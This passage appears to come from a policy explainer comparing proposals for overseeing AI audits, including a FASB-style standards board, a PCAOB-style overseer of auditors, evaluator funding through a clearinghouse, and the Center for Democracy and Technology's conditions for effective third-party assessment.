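Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising the methods and standards for AI audits. People who build audit methods and carry out audits would write the standards. Regulators and industry would cooperate, and the people AI affects would have a say. The board would issue guidance, which regulators could adopt and customers could put into contracts. It would favour broad principles over detailed rules and issue new guidance as questions came up, much as FASB does for accountants.

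The board's audits would establish facts. Manheim and colleagues compare this to accounting, where an insolvent company can pass an audit as long as its accounts show that it is insolvent. Similarly, an auditor could report that a model helps people commit a certain kind of abuse and let lawmakers decide whether to allow that. A company would fail the audit if it misrepresented its system, and the auditor should report the failure even if the company corrected the problem before release.

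However, a developer could ignore guidance that has no legal force. FASB's standards matter largely because the SEC recognises them and requires listed companies to follow them. Companies with seats or influence on a standards board might also keep its standards weak. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board wouldn't solve this problem, but expect that if it worked openly, a lack of progress would be obvious. Mueller and a co-author (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in a law article that careful institutional design and government support can manage both the lack of legal force and the risk of capture.

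### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a body with more power, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB writes standards for the auditors of listed companies, subject to the SEC's approval, and inspects and disciplines audit firms. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards, which it would revise at the pace of the private sector.

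An overseer could start policing auditors before anyone agreed how safe a model should be. It could punish an auditor for hiding a financial interest, accepting a developer's logs without checking them or claiming more than the evidence supported. Rules against these practices would deal with much audit-washing.

But the PCAOB's standards cover how auditors do their work, while FASB decides what should be in the accounts. An AI overseer modeled on the PCAOB could require an auditor to verify a developer's figure for how many attacks its filters stop. It could not decide whether that figure was good enough unless the government also gave it a standard-setting role like FASB's. The government could instead give that role to another body.

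Government approval would give the standards legitimacy but could slow their revision. The power to revoke accreditation would also be hard to use at first. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, so disqualifying one might leave a developer with nobody suitable to hire. The overseer could start with warnings and published inspection reports while the profession grows.

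Funding is another difficulty. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that industry funding of a new AI oversight body raises conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently produce the evaluations behind their safety claims or choose the outside assessors. If the money came through a clearinghouse, an assessor would have less reason to fear losing the next contract over an unfavorable report.

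### Conditions for good assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) starts with how an assessment system could fail by missing the most consequential causes of risk, neglecting the harms that affect people most, or protecting AI companies more than the public. Its example is Local Law 144, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

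The group describes eight factors that third-party assessment needs to be effective. These are conditions for policymakers to meet, so they have no authority until a legislature or agency adopts them. That body would also have to decide who writes the criteria and how often to revise them. The factors are therefore less complete than a proposal for a particular institution, but policymakers could use them to judge any proposed institution.

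Technical experts should not set all of the criteria alone. The Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in its comments to NTIA that a bias standard may have to specify how much worse a system can perform for one race or gender and still count as unbiased. Engineers can measure that gap, but they have no special expertise in how large a gap is fair. NTIA agreed that standards bodies may not be equipped to settle such questions alone, and concluded that setting norms and making companies follow them would take separate legal or regulatory requirements.
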